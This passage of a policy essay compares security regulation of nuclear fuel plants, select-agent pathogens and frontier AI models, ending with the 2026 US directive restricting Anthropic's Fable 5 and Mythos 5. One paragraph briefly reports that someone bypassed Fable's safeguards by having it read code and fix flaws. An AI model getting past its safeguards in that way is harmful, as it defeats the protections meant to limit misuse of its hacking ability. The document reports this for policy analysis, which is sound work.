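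The plant stayed closed for seven months. The NRC then changed the terms of its licence and gave the public 20 days to ask for a hearing. Nobody did, because the NRC had withheld the document announcing this right (Wald 2007, *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*, *New York Times*).

The secrecy began in 2004, when the Naval Reactors office found details of its fuel work on the NRC's website that it considered protected. The NRC then marked every document about the two Category I plants "Official Use Only", including the papers that explained the policy. It withdrew more than 1,740 documents from its public archive, according to CBS News.

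The spill became public only because a separate law requires the NRC to report serious incidents to Congress each year. It was one of three incidents at licensed sites that the NRC included in its report for 2006, published in spring 2007. World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* is based on that report. In July the NRC (2007) released the licence order and other papers and began to review its secrecy policy.

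Some of the information needed protection because it concerned fuel for warships. But the leaking pipe and the overlooked pit were safety matters, and the NRC could have told neighbours about them without revealing anything about submarines. By treating all documents about the two companies the same way, the NRC also hid its own handling of the accident from outside criticism.

### Sham firms and forged licences

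GAO has tested a different part of the licensing system by posing as a customer for radioactive sources, which industry uses in gauges and hospitals use to treat cancer. A thief could not make a nuclear bomb from these sources but could make a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The NRC licenses buyers in some states, and the other states issue their own licences under agreements with it.

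In 2007 GAO investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. The NRC mailed one of them a licence within 28 days without visiting it. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them dozens of devices. The other company had applied to a state, which said it would inspect the premises, so the investigators withdrew the application.

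The NRC tightened its checks on new applicants, including visits to their premises. In a GAO test published in 2016, three sham companies applied for licences. Two failed because officials scrutinised them closely enough. The third got a licence from state officials who accepted its assurances about what it would do later. It ordered material from one supplier, then used an altered copy of the licence to order more from another. Together the orders would have given it a category 2 quantity, which requires much stricter security than either order alone.

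In a test it reported in 2022, GAO forged licences instead of applying for one. Two suppliers accepted the forgeries and shipped the material, which the investigators refused on delivery. The suppliers did not have to confirm the licences with the regulator, because that rule covered only sales in categories 1 and 2 and the investigators had ordered category 3 amounts. Combined, those amounts could again have reached category 2.

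In April 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* proposed further changes to the security rules for the two highest categories, to make licensing and inspection more efficient. Those rules cover what the NRC calls "risk-significant" quantities, but the sham buyers had placed orders just below that level and combined them. A few undercover purchases exposed this gap, which regulators could not have found by reading applications from honest firms.

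### Mock attacks

The NRC has tested guards at power reactors with mock attacks since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It also tests the two Category I fuel plants. Inspectors first walk around the site, study the guards' positions and talk through possible assaults over a model of the plant. They then plan an attack on the site's weak points with help from the military's Special Operations Command. A trained team carries it out with simulated weapons and explosives, while a second shift of guards provides the site's actual security. At a reactor, the attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown. At a fuel plant, they may try to steal uranium.

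Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested security at 57 of the 68 nuclear plants, and that guards at 27 of those 57 had failed to stop the mock attackers. Owners knew the tests were coming and had strengthened their security beforehand. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned on nuclear security since before 2001.

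According to Lyman, the industry responded by pressing the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, objected. Other staff leaked the dispute to the press, and the NRC brought the tests back. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself while the NRC watched. Lyman believes the NRC was about to agree when the September 2001 attacks made that politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required a test at each plant every three years.

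Guards now do better in mock attacks. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises, and guards succeeded in 30 and failed in two. In the other, they saved the plant, but only after the attackers had reached some of the equipment. Guards failed eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, and the NRC rated every failure green, its lowest level of concern. The exercises are still easier than a surprise attack, because the plant is warned in advance and the attackers are not allowed to exceed the design basis threat.

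### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations. On security, the order called for fewer "unnecessary burdens" and a focus on credible risks. As a result, in February 2026 the NRC dropped three proposals for stronger security, including one for spent reactor fuel in underground storage (Nuclear News, *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, 2026).

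In April 2026 the commissioners voted that the NRC should stop running the mock attacks itself (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). After the current round ends in 2028, each plant will stage its own exercise and the NRC will observe. The NRC will also inspect cybersecurity at reactors every three years instead of every two, although 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025 were about cybersecurity. It will inspect reactors' material accounting only "as-needed".

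The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the changes as a way to meet the same goals with about half the resources. The NRC argues that it has learned from 25 years of experience which activities matter most, and that watching a plant's security as a whole reveals more than a long checklist does. Resident inspectors will still observe daily security, and the commissioners told staff to increase oversight promptly if a plant's performance gets worse.

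In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling because the company being tested will stage them. He also doubts that they are legal under the 2005 law, and notes that the NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners this option.

There are no results yet from exercises run by the plants under the new system, so nobody can show that they will be easier to pass. Even so, I find Lyman's objection to self-testing persuasive. Nearly half the plants failed in the 1990s after preparing for the tests, and GAO's undercover purchases worked because the people running them had no stake in a good result. A plant manager who designs the mock attack has a stake in the plant passing, and NRC observers can reduce this problem only if they are willing to reject a scenario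 that is too easy.

In June, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) made a broader proposal to replace many detailed instructions with general goals that each company could meet in its own way. Reactors would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and with the NRC's approval an owner could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces. Each guard at a reactor would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The Category I plants would hold at most three security exercises a year instead of four. The NRC expects the changes to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future costs. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry.

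The sharpest dispute is over what guards at reactors must prevent. They must now stop an attack that would cause significant damage to the core. The proposal would let an owner show instead that any release would keep the radiation dose outside the plant below a limit. The NRC argues that this would suit new designs, some of which have no conventional core, and that existing plants could comply by carrying on as before. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports the proposal as a responsible way to handle security at advanced reactors.

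The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that terrorists could then cause a meltdown worse than Three Mile Island even if the guards did their duty. It also argues that local police have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training to fight a well-armed group. The argument about police seems to me stronger for today's large reactors than for small ones that can cool themselves without power or operators. For those small reactors, the case depends on whether the NRC properly checks the owner's analysis.

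Critics and the NRC agree on one part of the proposal, tighter rules for Category II material. The current rules date from 1979. After 2001 the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I or Category III material, but not Category II, because no fuel plant then held any. Several new reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which can fall into Category II in large enough quantities. Sites that hold Category II material would have to detect a theft promptly and be able to delay anyone trying to take a large amount, although existing licensees could keep their approved plans.

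The comment period closed on 27 July 2026. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) reported that the NRC had completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, a rule on the evidence that applicants for reactor licences may use. The security rule was therefore still a proposal, while most of the cuts to reactor inspections had taken effect on 1 July.

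## Since 1996: dangerous pathogens and the vetting of each person

By the mid-1970s a company needed armed guards to keep a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it could keep anthrax or plague bacteria without telling anyone. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker and member of a white supremacist group, used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory to buy three vials of plague bacteria by post from a private culture collection. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal.

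### From shipments to people

Congress acted the next year out of concern about how easily people could obtain such organisms, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. From 1997, both the sender and the recipient of a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A laboratory that already had its cultures and shipped none did not have to register.

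In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point counts at least 22 people infected and five dead, and at least 30,000 who needed preventive antibiotics. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax.

Congress passed two laws in response. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for "restricted persons" to possess a select agent. Restricted persons include people convicted of or charged with a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and most citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register possession as well as shipments, and to submit the names of everyone who would have access so that the FBI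 could check them. Both requirements took effect in 2003.

### Bruce Ivins

The Justice Department eventually concluded that the letters came from inside the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its suspect, Bruce Ivins, had worked on anthrax vaccines there for more than two decades. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

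Whether or not Ivins was guilty, the case exposed a weakness in the vetting. He held a security clearance, and after 2003 he passed the new FBI check and worked with anthrax for several more years. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later read his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. The FBI check could not have revealed that history, because it counts mental illness only if a court or similar authority has ruled on it or committed the person to an institution.

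In July 2010 President Obama ordered officials to put the agents most open to deliberate misuse in a separate category, Tier 1. In the order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, he also noted concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs the select agent programme jointly with the CDC. According to its *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012), the new rules took effect in two steps, in December 2012 and April 2013.

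Anyone who works with a Tier 1 agent must now be assessed for suitability before getting access and kept under review afterwards. Staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own. The employer carries out the assessment and largely decides what it covers. The people judging a worker's suitability therefore see that worker every day, but they may be reluctant to lose a productive scientist.

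### How a private laboratory registers

Suppose a start-up wants to test a new antibiotic against plague, which is in Tier 1. The company first names a responsible official with the authority and training to make it comply. The application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and every person who will have access.

Each of those people sends the FBI a form and fingerprints for a security risk assessment. The FBI checks only databases, whereas investigators for a full clearance may also interview friends and former employers. Because the start-up is private, the company and the people who own or control it also need approval, a requirement from which public bodies are exempt. Approval lasts three years.

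The company must also write a biosafety plan, an emergency plan and a security plan based on the risks at its site, and must review and practise all three every year. For plague, it needs an alarm system and at least three barriers between the public and the bacteria. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers would delay an intruder for longer.

Inspectors then visit, and if they are satisfied, the company receives a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. Before it can get any plague from another laboratory, it also needs approval for that particular transfer. Once the vials arrive, staff record what each one contains, where they keep it, who takes it out and why.

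Changing the work usually requires amending the registration. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, 551 of which changed the description of the work. Some experiments need separate permission because of what they could create. The start-up would need this permission, for example, to deliberately breed plague that resists an important drug. Officials received two requests for such experiments in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

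The company must report a theft, loss or release immediately and follow up in writing within seven days. A loss is any failure to account for the material, even if it later turns up. A release includes a spill or needlestick that exposes a worker, so most releases never leave the building. Inspectors can come at any time without warning. Officials can suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it or refer the laboratory for a fine.

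### The figures for 2024

The latest annual figures are for 2024. The table gives access approvals, which slightly exceed the 8,902 people approved because some people work at more than one site:

| Type of organisation | Registered | Access approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 82 | 3,517 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 |
| For-profit companies | 39 | 1,221 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 |
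| Non-profit companies | 12 | 752 |
| Total | 230 | 9,225 |

Eight organisations were approved for the highest level of containment, where staff handle viruses such as Ebola. None was a for-profit company. The total number of organisations has fallen from 291 in 2015.

The FBI identified 18 restricted persons during the year, and the programme granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a mental health ruling. Four appealed and none succeeded. The refusal rate was below half a per cent, which could mean that the check deters unsuitable people from applying or that it is not strict enough, but these figures are not enough to tell which.

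Officials carried out 196 inspections and suspended or revoked no registrations. They referred one laboratory for a possible penalty over its inventory and records. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it issued 164 inspection reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. They recovered the material in one case and attributed the other eight to poor record-keeping, such as using up a vial without crossing it off. They also reported 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories, mostly ones that test samples from patients or animals. A hospital technician may open a blood culture on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contains a select agent.

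### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

Such figures depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University climbed into a chamber to clean it after an experiment with airborne *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes long-lasting fevers. She fell ill, and doctors diagnosed the infection in April, but the university did not report it.

Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, learned of the infection a year later by requesting the university's records under state law. The CDC's routine inspections had missed it. When the agency investigated, it also found that vials were missing and that people had worked with select agents without approval. It suspended all of the university's select agent work in June 2007, and the university paid a $1 million penalty the next year.

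Hammond could request those records because Texas A&M is a public university. A private company has no duty to release such records to the public, so its neighbours depend on the company being honest, an employee speaking up or an inspector happening to find out.

### Live anthrax in the post

Material that can no longer infect anyone falls outside the rules, which lets ordinary laboratories use dead anthrax spores to calibrate detectors. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated spores with gamma rays to kill them and shipped them as harmless. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of Dugway's samples.

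The shipments reached nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and nine foreign countries, over more than a decade. Investigators tested 33 batches still stored at Dugway and found live spores in 17. The staff had too often used a radiation dose that killed most spores but not all, then tested a small portion of each batch and treated a clean result as proof that the whole batch was dead. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

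More layers of regulation had not prevented this. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that the Defense Department has its own, stricter programme for safeguarding select agents. But security rules apply only to what staff believe is dangerous, and here a laboratory had certified live anthrax as inactivated, so the rules no longer covered it. Since 2017 laboratories have had to validate their inactivation procedures and keep certificates that trace each inactivated batch. Developers who claim to have removed a dangerous capability from an open-weight model ask the public to trust a similar test.

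### A warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside, the company Prestige Biotech kept about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some with labels such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. None of these pathogens is a select agent.

CDC staff read the labels and found no select agents, but did not test the contents. A committee of the House of Representatives criticised them in 2023 for not testing, because some vials had no labels or coded labels, and a witness remembered a freezer marked "Ebola". The city has since destroyed the material, so nobody can test it now. The company had neither registered nor taken federal research grants, and no agency was responsible for looking for laboratories like this one.

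Registered and respectable institutions also find dangerous samples they did not know they had. In 2014 government scientists clearing a storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Officials have recorded at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). Some of the samples had belonged to scientists who had left, and others were labelled with obsolete names. In September 2026 the CDC proposed a separate form for reporting such discoveries, which laboratories now report on the form for thefts, losses and releases. The comment period ended on 9 November. The new form should give officials better data on forgotten samples, but people who run secret laboratories are unlikely to use it.

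### Why a vial count says little

A scientist who wants anthrax can dip a wire loop into a vial, put the vial back and grow a new culture from what sticks to the loop. If the cells divide every half hour, one becomes about a million in ten hours. An inventory check would not reveal the theft, because the right number of vials would still be in the right freezer.

A discrepancy usually means little. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing, and dozens of FBI agents searched for them. Butler told the agents he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew the statement. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 other counts, mostly over research contracts, and he served about two years in prison. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

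A National Research Council committee argued in 2009 that laboratories should know what stocks they have, where they keep them and who has access to them, but that counting vials gives a false sense of security. Its reasoning explains why the American system relies so heavily on vetting each person. After an incident, an inventory can still help establish who had access, and it also shows when staff have mislaid vials.

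### Listed organisms and DNA made to order

The rules also rely on a list of named agents. Commercial firms now make DNA to order, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from fragments it had bought by post. Horsepox is not a select agent, but smallpox is, and the two viruses are built in much the same way.

The list also includes nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or that encode the active form of a listed toxin. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, the main gap is that the rules cover whole genomes but not shorter "sequences of concern". A customer could therefore buy parts of a virus from several suppliers without any of them selling a select agent. The customer would break the law only once they assembled the virus, when it may be too late.

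Listing dangerous sequences instead of organisms would be difficult, because many genes that help a pathogen cause disease also occur in harmless organisms, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence alone how a new combination will behave. So far, officials have added organisms to the list as the danger became apparent. In 2021 they added artificial hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19, and required approval before anyone makes one.

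A list of organisms also doesn't cover the equipment for growing and processing them. In a recent GAO test described in CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*, investigators used false identities to acquire four pieces of surplus government laboratory equipment that experts considered a biosecurity risk. The health and agriculture departments sold 1,316 items from 2022 to 2025 without assessing that risk.

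### What the rules cost research

When the CDC published its draft of the possession rules in December 2002, it expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year (Brickley, *Sweeping controls on select agents*). Far fewer institutions registered. Some had probably never planned to keep listed agents, and others destroyed or gave away their collections.

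In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tried to measure the laws' effect on science. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, along with the number of authors, their collaborations and US research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not on the list.

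Before the laws, American researchers published 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of funding, and afterwards three. For Ebola the number fell from 14 to six, while the control stayed the same, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, blamed much of the decline on paperwork. In Discover's *Study*, she describes researchers overwhelmed by records of how they moved, guarded and used their pathogens.

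Output per dollar did fall, but funding changed as well as the rules. By the West Point centre's figures, the main federal funder of biodefence research had a budget of $200 million for it in 2001 and an average of $1.6 billion a year afterwards. *Klebsiella* research, the control, had no comparable rise in funding, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money. A sudden rise in funding pays for buildings, equipment and newcomers who take years to publish, and vaccine work may produce few papers even when it succeeds. The fivefold increase is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what the rules cost anthrax research.

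Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more newcomers. Authors also came and went faster than before in anthrax and Ebola research, but not in the control. This faster turnover fits the complaint that the rules drove scientists away, but it also fits a boom that attracted people for a single grant.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence. In one published by the National Research Council in 2009, about 15 per cent of the American life scientists who replied said that concern about misuse had led them to change their work, for instance by dropping a project or a collaboration. Most of those approached did not reply, and the question was not specifically about the select agent rules. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman have argued that the harm to safety could outweigh the benefit. As *Pathogen Security* summarises their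 concern, rules that delay work on vaccines and treatments could leave society more vulnerable to the same diseases.

### Stevens and the duty to strangers

Pathogens have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so the victims of a laboratory theft must show under ordinary state law that the laboratory was careless. A 2005 law can protect companies that make or supply vaccines and drugs in a declared emergency, but it does not compensate these victims.

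Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a Florida tabloid publisher, was the first person to die from the 2001 anthrax letters. His widow, Maureen, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute that worked with anthrax. She argued that poor security at one of them had let the spores get out. The defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger hundreds of miles away whom a criminal had killed. A federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether state law recognised such a duty.

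The Florida court held in October 2008 that a laboratory handling such dangerous material owes the general public reasonable care to stop anyone from taking it and spreading it. People normally have no duty to prevent a third party's crime, but such a laboratory creates a foreseeable risk and controls the means of reducing it.

The ruling let the case go forward without deciding whether anyone had been careless. Maureen Stevens would still have had to prove where the spores came from and that better security would have kept them there. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault. The ruling binds only Florida's courts, though judges elsewhere may follow it. Even where they do, a start-up with $5 million could pay two settlements of that size but could not cover the damage from an epidemic.

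### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 officials removed five agents from the list, including three species of *Brucella*, but tightened the rules for the Nipah virus by moving it into Tier 1 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024). The *Brucella* species were among the agents laboratories registered most often, so removing them should make work on vaccines and diagnostic tests easier. Laboratories would also no longer have to report an infection like the one at Texas A&M to the programme, so reported releases will probably fall even if laboratories are no safer.

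The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, may fill part of that gap. Its current biosafety rules cover only research with engineered genetic material. In August 2026 it proposed extending them to natural disease agents, toxins and other hazards, and requiring reports of any confirmed or potential laboratory infection among workers. But NIH (2026) would impose these duties as a condition of its funding, so a company that takes no NIH money would not have to comply.

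A White House policy of July 2026 has the same limit. It ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters an organism in ways that could make it more harmful or contagious. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories could impede preparation for outbreaks. Under the policy, a group of federal agencies will consider whether privately funded work needs new regulations or legislation.

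## 2023 to December 2026: from licensing proposals to federal control over model releases

The select agent rules followed a fraud and then an attack, but calls to license frontier AI came before any comparable disaster. One early call came from OpenAI, which would itself need a licence. On 16 May 2023 its head, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of firms that broke safety standards. Six days later Altman and two colleagues wrote that the most powerful systems would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

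That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took up the idea, outlining a law under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Four other senators proposed a plan in April 2024 that covered only models more advanced than any yet built, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Sen. Reed's office. Developers would have needed a licence before releasing such a model. The licence could allow them to publish a low-risk model openly but might restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. Congress enacted neither plan.

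### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, and a review by Hatz covers 43 such works. Few organisations can afford the most advanced work in either field, and an accident or theft could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Nuclear law also provides institutions to copy, such as resident inspectors and pooled insurance, which anyone starting from a different comparison would have to invent.

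Critics think AI is being compared with the wrong kind of technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with a weapon. Such general-purpose technologies are used in thousands of products, and most of their effects depend on what people build with them, so one licensing authority would have to supervise much of the economy. In June 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing could not stop dangerous models from spreading, because training keeps getting cheaper, and that it would concentrate the market in a few firms. The failure of US export limits on encryption, one of Vermeer's four historical cases for RAND, gives their argument some support.

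Supporters can reply that governments often control one dangerous product of a general-purpose science. Chemistry is about as general as AI, but governments restrict the ingredients of nerve gas, and the Senate plans likewise covered only the most capable models. This argument is weaker for AI, because a model's dangerous and ordinary abilities are in the same file. For example, a model that can find flaws in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief.

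### An export rule that never took effect

President Biden chose reporting over licensing. His order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including who owned and held its weights and how those weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

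A week before that, Biden's Commerce Department had issued the first rule to treat model weights as controlled goods. The AI Diffusion Rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold, exempted many companies based in the United States and closely allied countries, and did not cover published weights. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply. The department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

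The threshold would have become outdated quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If methods kept improving at that pace, a developer could by December 2026 match a model from January 2025 with about a seventh of the computing power. Unregulated models would by then have performed as well as a model that only just exceeded the threshold when the rule came out.

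### Security duties in California, New York and Europe

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to protect their most powerful models against theft with reasonable safeguards, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires less. Since January 2026 large frontier developers have had to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must follow their framework, but they choose how much security to promise in it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with a cursory, general description.

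SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a company discovered that a spy had copied its weights but no one had used the copy yet, this law would not require it to tell the state. By contrast, a laboratory that lost a vial of plague bacteria would have to report the loss immediately, even if no one fell ill.

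New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has nearly the same transparency provisions. It also gives the state's financial regulator some power to write more detailed rules, though Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a signatory must list the kinds of attackers its security is meant to withstand, which must include disloyal insiders and outside criminals. It must also report a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days. The list of attackers resembles the design basis threat for nuclear sites, except that the AI company largely chooses the attackers itself, while the NRC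 chooses them for a fuel plant.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the stricter ones failed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This is also the main difference from nuclear licensing, where a fuel company likewise proposes its own security plan but the NRC can reject it.

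### Executive Order 14409

Federal policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Bullock writes that until then the administration had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks, and that its AI policy had consisted mainly of trying to override state laws.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, decides which models qualify. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered.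 They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The legal website Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute authorising it. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section sets up the hardest part of a mandatory system, a government test for identifying when a model has become dangerous.

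The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service adds that dangerous models could be missed if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find the problem. The order concerns the release of models, while a separate presidential memorandum of 5 June deals with theft. The memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support.

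### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a directive to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the directive and explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans. The control was aimed at hacking ability, but it took away a product used by hundreds of millions of people. This is the strongest evidence so far for critics of the nuclear comparison.

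According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government how to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable found were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns had caused the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Most of what the public knows about the bypass therefore comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in playing it down.

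Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Such a letter is private and takes effect at once. It also avoids the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments required for an ordinary licence application, as Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July.

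The weak point is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a customer who puts a question to Fable receives only an answer, not the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, since the department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory might distil the model from its answers. But the rules exempt compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like their source code.

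The department had a stronger case for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the file probably does release the technology. For these employees, the letter in effect made access to the weights depend on nationality. This was similar to the Navy's rule on reactor drawings but somewhat looser, because the export rules, unlike the Navy's, treat green card holders like citizens.

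The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, on the ground that it now had appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

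### Who gets access

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners, and it gave the government their names. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. According to Fortune (2026), it also described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

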